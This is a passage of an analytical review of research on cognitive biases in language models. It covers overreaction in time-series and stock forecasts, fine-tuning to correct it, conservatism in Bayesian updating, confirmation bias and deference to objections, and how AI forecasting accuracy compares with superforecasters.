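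A small gap at the low end can arise without any error in judgement, because the benchmark answer uses the true ρ, while participants have to estimate it from about 40 values. When ρ is 0, such an estimate has a standard error of about 0.16. Someone who knows only that ρ lies between 0 and 1 will never estimate it below 0, so their best estimates will average between 0.1 and 0.15. This can explain a perceived persistence of 0.1 on a series of unrelated numbers, but not one of 0.6.

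### Forecast errors and forecast revisions

Afrouzi and colleagues also measured overreaction with a regression that does not require the experimenter to know ρ:

forecast error = a + b × forecast revision

Participants forecast each value twice, first two rounds ahead and then one round ahead. The revision is the second forecast minus the first, and the error is the outcome minus the second forecast.

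Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the series stands at 0. The forecaster who perceives a ρ of 0.6 predicts 0 for the round after next. The next value is 10, so the forecaster raises that prediction to 6. The outcome will be 2 on average, so the average error is −4. Over a long series, in which the starting value also varies, this forecaster's b is about −0.52. A negative b means that outcomes tend to fall below the forecast after an upward revision, which is the sign of overreaction. If the forecaster had raised the prediction only to 1, the average error would have been +1, and a forecaster who regularly revises too little has a positive b. A forecaster who uses each new value correctly has a b of 0, because their revisions don't predict their errors.

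The coefficient b does not reliably measure the size of an error. On a series with a ρ of 0, a forecaster with a perceived persistence of 1 has a b of −0.5. A forecaster with a perceived persistence of 0.5 has a b of −0.8, even though its forecasts are half as far from the truth. Noise in the forecasts also makes b negative, even without any bias. If the second forecast is too high by chance, the revision is too high and the error too low by the same amount.

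### Overreaction in Qwen3-32B

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave this task to the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, with the past values as numbers in the prompt. The table compares the model's coefficients with those of a hypothetical forecaster who always repeats the latest value, for whom b is −(1 − ρ)/2. The last column shows the model's results when the prompt defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it.

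| ρ | b if forecasts repeat the latest value | b, Qwen3-32B | b, Qwen3-32B with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.456 | −0.438 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.448 | −0.344 |
| 0.4 | −0.30 | −0.365 | −0.286 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | −0.362 | −0.224 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.315 | −0.155 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.260 | −0.150 |

All the coefficients for Qwen3-32B are negative and statistically significant at the 1% level. As with people, b is most negative when ρ is 0 and least negative when ρ is 1. This resemblance is only weak evidence that the model makes its errors for the same reasons people do, because a forecaster who always repeats the latest value produces the same ordering.

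Repeating the latest value cannot fully explain the result, because that is the correct forecast when ρ is 1, and the model's coefficient b was still −0.260 there. The model may have expected recent movements to continue, forecasting a further rise after a rise. Noise could also produce this coefficient. If both forecasts scattered around the latest value with a standard deviation of about 15, b would be −0.26. Gao and colleagues had the model choose the most probable token at each step, which removes nearly all the variation between runs of one prompt, but errors can still vary haphazardly between prompts.

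The spread of the forecasts is easier to interpret. When ρ is 0, the correct forecast never changes, yet the model's forecasts of the next value had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as the series' standard deviation of 20.

Part of this recency may come from how the researchers asked the question. They asked the model for the change from the latest value rather than the next value, because people looking at a graph seem to start from its last point. An answer of "no change" therefore repeats the latest value and implies a perceived persistence of 1. A model that found no pattern in the series would plausibly give small changes, which would look like strong recency. Asking the same model for the next value directly would show how much of the effect depends on the wording.

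Gao and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. Telling the model "You are a sophisticated rational investor" made almost no difference. Warning it about extrapolation moved b towards zero at every ρ, and most of the resulting coefficients are fairly close to those of a forecaster who repeats the latest value. The warning may have discouraged the model from projecting trends without leading it to expect a return to the mean. The small change at ρ = 0 is uninformative, because b can stay the same or become more negative there even when the forecasts improve.

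### Forecasts of stock returns

Economists first reported this kind of recency in language models' forecasts of share prices. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) used data from Forcerank, an online contest in which people ranked ten stocks by how they expected them to perform over the next week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks from their previous 12 weekly returns, without names or dates. The latest week had more than ten times the weight of the week before in the model's rankings, compared with about three times in people's. Actual returns showed the opposite pattern, as stocks that had just done well tended to do slightly worse afterwards.

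Chen and colleagues also combined the overall strength of the response to past returns with how fast the weights fade, and obtained a degree of extrapolation of 38.1 for GPT-4o and 12.09 for people. These figures are not quite comparable, because the contestants could also use news and their knowledge of the companies. Past returns explained only 3.4% of the variation in the contestants' rankings, compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o. A forecaster who has only past returns will naturally respond to them more strongly. The ratio between the weights on the last two weeks is less sensitive to this difference in information.

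GPT-4o differed from people in one respect. It reacted most to recent gains, whereas people reacted more to losses than to gains, so it did not simply reproduce the contestants' judgements.

A ranking shows the order in which the model placed the stocks but not how much their predicted returns differed, and the model had to give an order even if it predicted almost no difference. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by asking Qwen3-32B for a numerical forecast of the next month's return. They gave it the previous 12 monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500, again without names or dates, for about 52,000 combinations of company and month between 2016 and 2024.

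They then regressed the forecasts on the past 12 months of returns. The latest month had a weight of 0.394, the month before it 0.111, and the earliest month 0.025. If one stock had returned 10 percentage points more than another in the latest month, the model's forecast for it was about 3.9 points higher, other things being equal. The same regression with actual returns in place of the forecasts gave the latest month a weight of −0.048, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Unlike for a generated series, nobody knows the correct weight exactly, but 0.394 is far too high whether stocks reverse slightly or not at all.

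The investor prompt raised the weight on the latest month to 0.430, and the warning about extrapolation lowered it to 0.234. Because prompts had a limited effect in both tasks, Gao and colleagues infer that the bias lies in the model's parameters. They suggest that the model absorbed it from financial text during pretraining, and that people's preferences may have reinforced it in post-training. The limited effect of two prompts cannot establish either origin. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version, as Owusu and colleagues did for anchoring, would be a more direct test.

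### Correction by fine-tuning

Prompts did not remove the errors, so Gao and colleagues trained the model further on examples of better forecasts. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small number of trainable ones, usually less than 1% of the total. If a layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted layer multiplies it by W + BA, where the trainable matrices B and A are much smaller than W. The procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

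For the first task, the researchers generated 128 new series for each value of ρ, which gave about 30,000 training examples. The target answer was the correct forecast rather than the next value in the series, so random shocks did not add noise to the targets. On unseen test series, b ranged from −0.073 to −0.003 across the six values of ρ and never differed significantly from zero. It was −0.073 when ρ was 0 and −0.027 when ρ was 1.

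These coefficients alone would not prove that the forecasts improved. When ρ is 0, outcomes are unrelated to forecasts. If the first and second forecasts of a value are also uncorrelated, b depends only on how much each varies:

b = −(variance of second forecast) / (variance of first forecast + variance of second forecast)

After training, the standard deviation fell from 18.9 to 4.0 for the second forecast, but only from 21.2 to 12.1 for the first. The formula gives about −0.44 before training and −0.10 afterwards, close to the reported values. If both forecasts had improved equally, the coefficient b would have stayed near −0.5. It moved towards zero partly because the forecasts made two rounds ahead remained poor. Their average rose from 3.0 to 6.0 after training, further from the correct answer of 0.

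The spread of the one-round-ahead forecasts is better evidence. The next table compares it with the spread of the series and of the correct forecasts, both computed from the rule that generates the series. The table omits ρ = 1 because a series with that value has no fixed spread.

| ρ | Standard deviation of series | Correct forecasts | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
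| 0.2 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

The original model's forecasts varied about as much as the series at every ρ, while the fine-tuned model's varied about as much as they should. No single rule, such as halving the latest value, would achieve this for all five series, so the fine-tuned model must have learned to judge from the past values how persistent a series was. Fine-tuning therefore corrected the model's forecasts of the next value, at least on series like those in the training data. Gao and colleagues did not report tests on series with other means, shock sizes or values of ρ.

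Nobody knows the correct forecast for stock returns, so Gao and colleagues used a different training target, the returns that followed. They trained the model on data from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 2016 to 2024. The weight on the latest month fell from 0.394 to −0.120, and the weights on earlier months also became negative. They describe this as a correction of the bias.

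A change of sign needs a different explanation from a fall to zero. Training rewarded the model for expecting recent winners to do worse, and it may have learned that rule without learning anything general about how to weigh recent data. It also seems to have learned the rule too strongly, possibly because reversals were stronger in the training years. Its weight of −0.120 is two and a half times the −0.048 in actual returns, and lies outside the 95% interval around the actual-returns figure.

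The new forecasts were still more useful than the old ones. Before fine-tuning, stocks with higher forecasts went on to have slightly lower returns. Afterwards, returns were about 0.14 percentage points higher for each extra point in the forecast, so the differences between forecasts were about seven times too large. Fine-tuning also made the forecasts too high on average. Actual returns and the original model's forecasts both averaged 1.1% a month, while the fine-tuned model's forecasts averaged 2.9%.

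Testing the stock-trained model on data with another pattern could distinguish the two explanations. The researchers could give it a generated series with a ρ of 0.8 and a latest value of 10. It would forecast 8 if it had learned to weigh recent data correctly, but much less, perhaps even a negative number, if it had only learned to expect reversals. Without such a test, the stock results show only that fine-tuning can replace one response to recent data with a more accurate one, not that it removed a general tendency towards recency.

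### Why larger models did better in another experiment

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about models' beliefs. They gave 12 models a set of questions from the psychology of judgement, ten of which concerned beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Smaller and older models did worse. But several of the questions are famous, so the larger models may have memorised the answers.

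This objection does not apply to Bini and colleagues' version of the forecasting task. They generated 100 new series for each ρ and showed them as charts to the six models that could read images. Each model made five rounds of forecasts. When forecasting the next value, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro perceived persistence close to the true ρ throughout. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash perceived too much persistence, especially when the true ρ was low, as people do. The paper plots these estimates but does not give their numerical values.

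Model size could reconcile this with the results for Qwen3-32B. With 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B is probably much closer in size to Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash than to the three models that did well, although the companies have not published the sizes of those models. GPT-4o makes this explanation less certain. Bini and colleagues class it as a smaller version of GPT-4, but it is newer, its size is unknown, and it scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge.

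The experiments also differed in what they showed the models and what they asked for. A chart makes it easy to see that a series keeps returning to the same level, which may be harder to notice in a list of 40 numbers. But GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overreacted even with charts, so the charts cannot be the only reason for the difference. Bini and colleagues asked for future values rather than for a change, which would have emphasised the latest value. They also kept each model's earlier forecasts in the conversation, which may have made later ones more consistent.

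Finally, Bini and colleagues measured perceived persistence, while Gao and colleagues measured b. Random errors in a model's forecasts make b negative, but they make the slope that defines perceived persistence less precise without biasing it. A model with noisy but unbiased forecasts would therefore do well on perceived persistence and badly on b. Computing perceived persistence from Qwen3-32B's forecasts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, and would need no new data.

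The three large models did less well on longer forecasts. When Bini and colleagues asked for the value five rounds ahead, perceived persistence was too high for all three, again mostly at low values of ρ. People's longer forecasts are also more biased than their short ones. The size of the models' bias is hard to judge because perceived persistence is here the fifth root of the weight on the latest value. A model that gives the latest value a weight of 0.01, when the correct weight is 0, has a perceived persistence of 0.40, but its forecast after a value of 10 would be wrong by only 0.1.

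The bias also appeared in forecasts of the next value when the researchers told the three models more about the process, including its formula and the fact that ρ lay between 0 and 1. The same information had made no difference to people. Bini and colleagues suggest that extra information can overload a model. The stated range may instead have drawn the models' estimates of ρ towards the middle, which would raise them most when the true ρ was low. Testing a prompt that gave the formula without the range would help to separate these explanations.

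### Recent in time or last in the prompt

When a prompt lists a series from oldest to newest, the latest value also comes last. If a model gives that value heavy weight, the cause could therefore be its date or its position in the prompt, and only the date is relevant to the forecast.

Guo and Vosoughi, in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, found that the position of information influences a range of language models, and that changes to training and prompts reduced this effect with varying success. People's judgements can depend on whether they are asked for one after each piece of evidence or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, tested whether the same is true of language models and found that many diverged from people. The researchers also found stronger position effects in newer models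 than in their predecessors, so progress on other judgement tasks does not guarantee progress on this one.

The order of the text alone can hardly explain some of the forecasting evidence. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with price charts instead of lists of returns, and GPT-4o still gave the most weight to the latest weeks, although the weights were smaller. A chart is not a sequence of words, but its newest prices are always at the right-hand edge, so a price's position still depends on its date.

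Reversing the list would separate the effect of a value's date from the effect of its position in the prompt. The experimenter would label each value with its date and list the newest value first in half of the prompts. If the model still gave the newest value the most weight in those prompts, it would be giving too much weight to recent data. If it instead gave the most weight to the oldest value, which would now come last, its apparent recency in the usual format would be an effect of the layout.

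## Conservatism in language models' belief updates

Language models often give too much weight to the latest value in a series, but small pretrained models seem to give too little weight to written evidence. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared how much such models change their probabilities after new information with the change Bayes' rule prescribes. Every model they tested had an update slope (actual change relative to prescribed change) below 1.

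### Updates compared with the model's own likelihoods

In the experiments with two bags of chips, the experimenter decides how likely each colour is. Nobody knows the equivalent likelihoods for ordinary text, so Imran and colleagues took them from the model. In one example, the prior is the probability that the model gives to "Jane Austen" after a sentence about literature and the words "My favourite author is". The posterior is the probability it gives to the same name when the text has already said that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". For the likelihood, the researchers put the author's name first and measured the probability that the model then gives to a preference for "social observers".

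They did the same for William Shakespeare and compared two quantities:

expected change = ln [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]

observed change = ln (posterior odds of Austen over Shakespeare) − ln (prior odds)

Under Bayes' rule, if a model assigns the evidence eight times as much probability after Austen as after Shakespeare, reading the evidence should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by eight. Comparing pairs of names spares the researchers from listing every author the text could mention.

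GPT-4o generated the material, which covers ten categories, such as novelists. Each category has at least five names, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening passages. Using every pair of names gave 6,460 cases per model. These contain less information than 6,460 independent cases would, because five names make ten pairs but only four independent comparisons.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed changes. Imran and colleagues preferred it to an average error because a model that gave every token the same probability would have no error, since both changes would always be zero. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would have a perfect BCC of 1, but its update slope (here, the slope of the line that best predicts the observed changes from the expected ones)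 would be 0.5.

The table shows the two measures for a small and a large model from each family. The last column is calculated from their figures, as explained below.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Update slope | Highest slope compatible with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 1.54 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 0.93 |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.340 | 1.33 |
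| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 0.85 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 | 0.594 | 0.295 | 0.84 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 0.87 |

Larger models were more coherent. Across all the models tested, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. The slopes mostly rose with size too, but stayed far below 1.

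Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has a slope of 0.457. If it starts at a probability of 50% and reads evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, it should update to 8/9, or about 89%. With this slope, it multiplies the odds by only 8^0.457, or about 2.6, so its probability rises to about 72%.

### How much of the shortfall is noise

A regression slope can fall below 1 without any conservatism if the expected changes contain noise. Here the noise can come from wording. "Social observers" and "writers who observe society" mean almost the same thing, yet a model may give them different likelihood ratios. The wording that the researchers happened to use therefore adds an irrelevant component to each expected change. If this component is unrelated to the rest,

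measured slope = true slope × (variance of expected changes without noise / variance of expected changes as measured)

If half of the measured variance came from wording, a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 0.5, an effect known as attenuation. Noise in the observed changes scatters the points around the line without flattening it.

The BCC limits the possible attenuation, because noise that flattens the line also weakens the correlation. The share of the variance that is not noise must be at least the square of the BCC. For Llama 3.1 8B, that minimum is 0.739², or about 0.55, so the true slope is at most 0.457/0.739², or about 0.84. At that slope, the evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 would take the model from 50% to 85%, close to the correct 89%.

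Noise alone could thus explain the low slopes of the two smallest models in the table. If wording affects the expected and observed changes independently, noise cannot fully explain the low slopes of the other eight, though their true shortfall could be much smaller than the published slopes suggest.

Imran and colleagues also found that the slope was lower when the evidence was a less probable piece of text. The pieces of evidence about novelists range from two words to more than thirty. Longer texts are less probable because a text's probability is a product over all its tokens. Each token can also add noise from wording, so long texts may have lower slopes because their likelihoods are noisier. Alternatively, long texts may tend to be stronger evidence, and models may underreact more to strong evidence, as people did in Augenblick and colleagues' experiments. The researchers did not determine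 the cause. Averaging the log-likelihoods of several paraphrases of each piece of evidence would reduce the noise, and the slope would then rise if noise was responsible.

Some errors do not fit the definition of conservatism, which requires movement in the right direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the observed and expected changes had the same sign in only 74.7% of cases. Many of the mismatches may be harmless, because the material was designed to include evidence that favours none of the names, and the sign of a change close to zero means little. Still, the slope averages over updates that were too small, updates in the wrong direction and possibly some that were too large.

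The benchmark is also questionable, because the likelihood comes from a text that names the author first and the posterior from a text that gives the evidence first. People may write different things in the two orders. For example, someone who has just named Jane Austen has less reason to add that they like social observers than someone who is leading up to her name. A model that predicted both kinds of text perfectly could therefore have a slope other than 1.

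Finally, these were all pretrained models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Post-training and written reasoning could each change how models respond to evidence, so the result may not extend to the systems people now use.

### Newer models on problems with a known answer

An answer can be wrong because the person or model misjudges the evidence or because they misuse the starting probability. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe a rule from economics, Grether's α-β model, that separates the two. With two hypotheses it is

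log-odds after = α × log-odds before + β × ln (likelihood ratio)

Under Bayes' rule, both α and β equal 1. A β below 1 gives the evidence too little weight, which is conservatism. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect, the mistake Tversky and Kahneman's participants made when they ignored the numbers of engineers and lawyers.

Jhang tested this kind of problem in Experiment C, with the same six configurations as the anchoring experiment. The models received 20 new scenarios that stated how common something was, how often a test detected it and how often the test gave a false alarm. The base rate was 1%, 10% or 30%. For a test with 90% detection and 10% false alarms, the correct probabilities after a positive result at those base rates are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%.

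Jhang regressed the log-odds of the answers on the log-odds of the base rate. The slope measures α, the weight a model gives the base rate, rather than β, the weight it gives the evidence, so it cannot rule out conservatism. A model with an α of 1 and a β of 0.5 would answer 2.9%, 25% and 56%, and its slope would be exactly 1. Its mistake would show up in the average distance between its answers and the correct ones, in percentage points.

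| Configuration | Slope on base rate | Average error, single answer | Average error, five weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.000 | 0.002 | less than 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.002 | 0.022 | 0.67 |

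The errors for single answers are so small that both α and β must have been almost exactly 1. Even Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, showed no conservatism. However, the prompts supplied every number that Bayes' rule needs. They asked for a direct answer without tools but fixed the format of only the last line, so the models may still have worked through the formula first. The experiment shows that the models can apply the rule to a textbook problem, whereas Imran and colleagues studied how a model's predictions change when it reads a sentence, which involves no explicit calculation.

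In a smaller exploratory test, Jhang put the numbers into prose stories and switched off reasoning in four of five models. When the models gave a single estimate, gpt-oss-120b, which could still reason, had an average error of 0.07 points. The average error was 11 points for Gemma 4 26B, 16 for GPT-4o-mini, 24 for Nemotron 3.5 Super and 26 for Qwen3-8B. The test used only eight stories, and most answers were on unusual scales such as 0 to 13, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

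A model can make large errors without being conservative. On the ordinary percentage scale, Qwen3-8B repeated a number from the story in 14 of 32 answers. Repeating the base rate would mean ignoring the evidence, but repeating the detection rate would be the opposite mistake, since it ignores the base rate. The models seem to struggle mostly with the arithmetic. In a later preregistered test with four models, asking them to calculate step by step cut the average error from 5.1 points to 0.8.

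### Evidence without stated probabilities

Court testimony is closer to the evidence people usually have to weigh. Cheng and colleagues took criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and divided the testimony into items. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-8B, acted as the court. They received the evidence in three rounds, gave the probability of guilt and decided whether to convict. The items most favourable to the prosecution came first in one condition and last in the other.

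Without instructions on how to update, the models approximated Bayesian updating but with "predictable non-Bayesian deviations". Their conviction rates rose with the strength of the evidence and were partly independent of its order. By the last round, a model has seen the same items in both conditions, so any remaining systematic difference is an error.

The size of the updates is harder to assess. For trials in which the items were roughly independent, Cheng and colleagues multiplied their likelihood ratios to get an approximate Bayesian answer. The larger models' probabilities correlated moderately with this answer, and the smaller models' correlated more weakly. As with the BCC, the correlation could be high even if every update were too small. A further limitation is that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the strength of each item, although human raters largely agreed with its labels.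 If two witnesses partly repeat each other, multiplying their likelihood ratios also counts the shared part twice. The approximate answer is then too extreme, and a court that weighed the testimony correctly would look conservative.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on short everyday scenes in which human annotators had marked whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In all 15 configurations, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. The annotators did not record how large the change should be, so Jhang draws no conclusion about conservatism.

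The study does show two ways in which a model can appear conservative. First, models tend to give probabilities near 0% or 100%, and a model that starts at 100% cannot go higher, however strong the new evidence is. Second, introducing the new sentence with "Someone said that" reduced the size of the update in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2 to 9 points. Some of this reduction may be reasonable distrust of the source, which, as Noor and Yang showed, can look like conservatism. But the wording also made some models more likely to update in the wrong direction, which distrust cannot justify.

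The most direct claim of conservatism in real forecasts comes from EvolveCast, a 2025 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues. Models forecast events from the prediction platform Metaculus before and after reading a news item, and the researchers compared them with the platform's human forecasters over the same period. According to Jhang, the EvolveCast researchers say that the models' updates tend to be too small, but their main text does not directly compare the size of those updates with the human community's. Such a comparison would also be imperfect, because the community may have reacted to other news during that time.

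The evidence of conservatism is therefore stronger for small pretrained models than for recent ones. The experiment with the newest models and exact benchmark answers found no conservatism, and the more realistic studies lack a reliable standard for how much a model should update.

### Evidence against an answer already given

In most of these tests the model had not yet committed itself to an answer. In a conversation, the model also reads its own earlier answers, which might influence how it treats new evidence. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) studied this in *DERELAB*, using general rules that allow exceptions. For example, the rule that birds fly supports the conclusion that a particular bird flies, until one learns that it is a penguin. They replaced the names of real things with invented words such as "Kitylu", so that a model could not rely on remembered facts, and a program worked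 out the correct answer after every step.

Each conversation starts with some rules and a hypothesis, then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model judges whether the hypothesis follows, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". In the part of the benchmark on default rules, it also judges whether the new fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect.

To measure confirmation bias, Sadhu and colleagues looked at the turns that followed a "yes" from the model and compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the hypothesis with its accuracy when the fact defeated it. If a model were right 95% of the time after supporting facts and 80% of the time after defeating ones, the bias gap would be 15 points. They also calculated an odds ratio, which would be

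(95 × 20) / (5 × 80) = 4.75

where 1 means no asymmetry. Nearly all of the nine models handled supporting facts better than defeating ones. Several correctly reported that a fact weakened the hypothesis and then kept their conclusion anyway.

Conservatism could produce that last result. For example, a model might give the hypothesis a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and then read a fact that should divide the odds by 100. The correct probability is now 16%. With an update slope of 0.5, the model divides the odds by only 10 and ends at 66%. It lowers the probability, but not by enough to change its answer from "yes".

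But the asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. The correct response is to repeat "yes" after a supporting fact and to change the answer after a defeating one. A model that always repeated its previous answer would therefore be right every time in the first case and wrong every time in the second, even though it treated both kinds of fact the same way. Exceptions may also be harder to reason about than confirmations. The task was difficult in general for some models, and GPT-5.1 correctly answered only 64% of the easier questions about default rules.

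Turns on which the model had answered "unknown" offer a fairer comparison, because it then has to change its answer whether the new fact supports the hypothesis or defeats it. If the gap disappeared on those turns, the problem would not be exceptions themselves. Presenting all the facts at once, with no earlier answers in the text, would test more directly whether commitment to an earlier answer matters. If the model still missed the exceptions, such commitment could not be the cause.

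### Why a model can resist evidence and still yield to criticism

A model that resists evidence against its answer may still yield to criticism, because it can give too much weight to its own answer and also overestimate how reliable its critics are. Unlike a fact that bears on the question itself, an objection is evidence only to the extent that the critic is likely to be right.

Suppose the information available to a language model supports answer A by 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Once the model has written "A", it treats that answer as extra support and doubles the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. This is a mistake because the answer came from the same information and adds no new evidence.

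Now the model reads a fact that favours answer B by 4 to 1. It should reduce the probability of A to 43% and switch to B. Instead, its odds on A fall from 6 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, so it keeps its answer. In another conversation, the user objects without giving a reason. Such objections favour B by only 2 to 1, so A should still be at 60%. But if the model treats the objection as favouring B by 10 to 1, its probability for A falls to 38% and it switches, even though the objection is weaker evidence than the fact that failed to change its answer.

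Models appear to give other people's opinions considerable weight. In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged which of two options was better in everyday decisions, such as those about software settings and insurance. An independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended one of the options. GPT-6.1 Sol judged an option 50 percentage points more likely to be better when the adviser recommended it than when the adviser recommended the alternative. For Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning, the difference was 72 points. Labelling an option as the status quo made a difference of less than 1 point for either model when the prompt said that the label was random.

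A 50-point difference is roughly what one would expect if the adviser was right three times out of four. That may be a sensible assumption about an informed adviser, and the prompts did not state the adviser's accuracy, so these figures do not show an error. A difference this large would be excessive if the advice came from a user who objected to an answer without knowing much about the subject. The models also had no earlier answer, so the experiment measures how they respond to advice, not how readily they revise an answer.

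Two findings summarised by Jhang suggest that the weight models give a claim depends on more than its content. Bajaj and Tiganj found that models defer more readily to a previous answer when it is labelled as a human expert's. Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer claims from institutions to those from individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse this preference. Repetition by the same source adds little or no evidence, so a user who restates an objection could sway a model more than the objection warrants.

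An experiment could separate the two tendencies by varying whether the model sees its earlier answer and whether the same counterargument appears as a plain statement or as a user's objection. The effect of showing the answer would measure how strongly the model holds on to it, and the effect of attributing the counterargument to a user would measure deference. Both measurements need a benchmark answer, which the experimenter could supply by stating how often the user is right. Without one, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a model that changes its mind after an objection is correcting a mistake or abandoning a correct answer.

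## Leaning towards yes or no in forecasts of events

Forecasts of real events can be checked against what happens, whereas many conversations have no such standard of correctness. Forecasts also let us compare AI systems directly with skilled people, and by 2026 the best of each were close in overall accuracy. But two equally accurate forecasters can make opposite errors, with one saying yes too readily and the other no. Detecting these errors takes a different kind of test from measuring overall accuracy.

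### How accurate AI forecasts have become

ForecastBench is an ongoing competition in which AI systems give probabilities for future events, so they cannot have memorised the answers. Their forecasts are compared with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several systems now perform at a level statistically indistinguishable from that median. The leading system, Cassi AI's, is a pipeline that splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

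"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Google DeepMind's entry and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 14% of the time. For Cassi AI's system, the figure is 41%. Both percentages are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it.

The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The institute therefore has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a superforecasting company with an interest in the result, makes the fixed human score its main complaint in *Not So Fast*. A superforecaster quoted in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually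 Said About ForecastBench* adds that when several AI systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Cassi AI's system ranks above the superforecasters on these questions. However, *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), points out that entrants receive the market price with each question. In August 2026, it counted 442 entrants that had scored worse than that price and none that had clearly beaten it. An entrant could therefore do well by copying the market.

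Results from forecasting tournaments are similar. Professional forecasters still did slightly better than the bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting firm, compares such results to exhibition matches.

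Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, remain harder for AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on these questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought the models were weaker than the top superforecasters.

### Why an accuracy score hides the direction of errors

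Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, adjusted for difficulty. The basic Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For an event with a true probability p, a forecast f has an average score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If an event has a 0.4 probability of happening, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.3 have the same expected Brier score, 0.25. The first is ten points too high and the second ten points too low, but the score squares the errors, so it doesn't show their direction.

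Comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened shows whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, but not why. Suppose every question asks whether a bill will pass. Forecasts that are too high could come from overestimating how many bills parliaments pass, or from a tendency to favour whatever outcome the question names. Asking whether each bill will fail would separate these explanations, because a tendency to favour the named outcome would also raise the forecasts of failure.

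### True claims and altered claims

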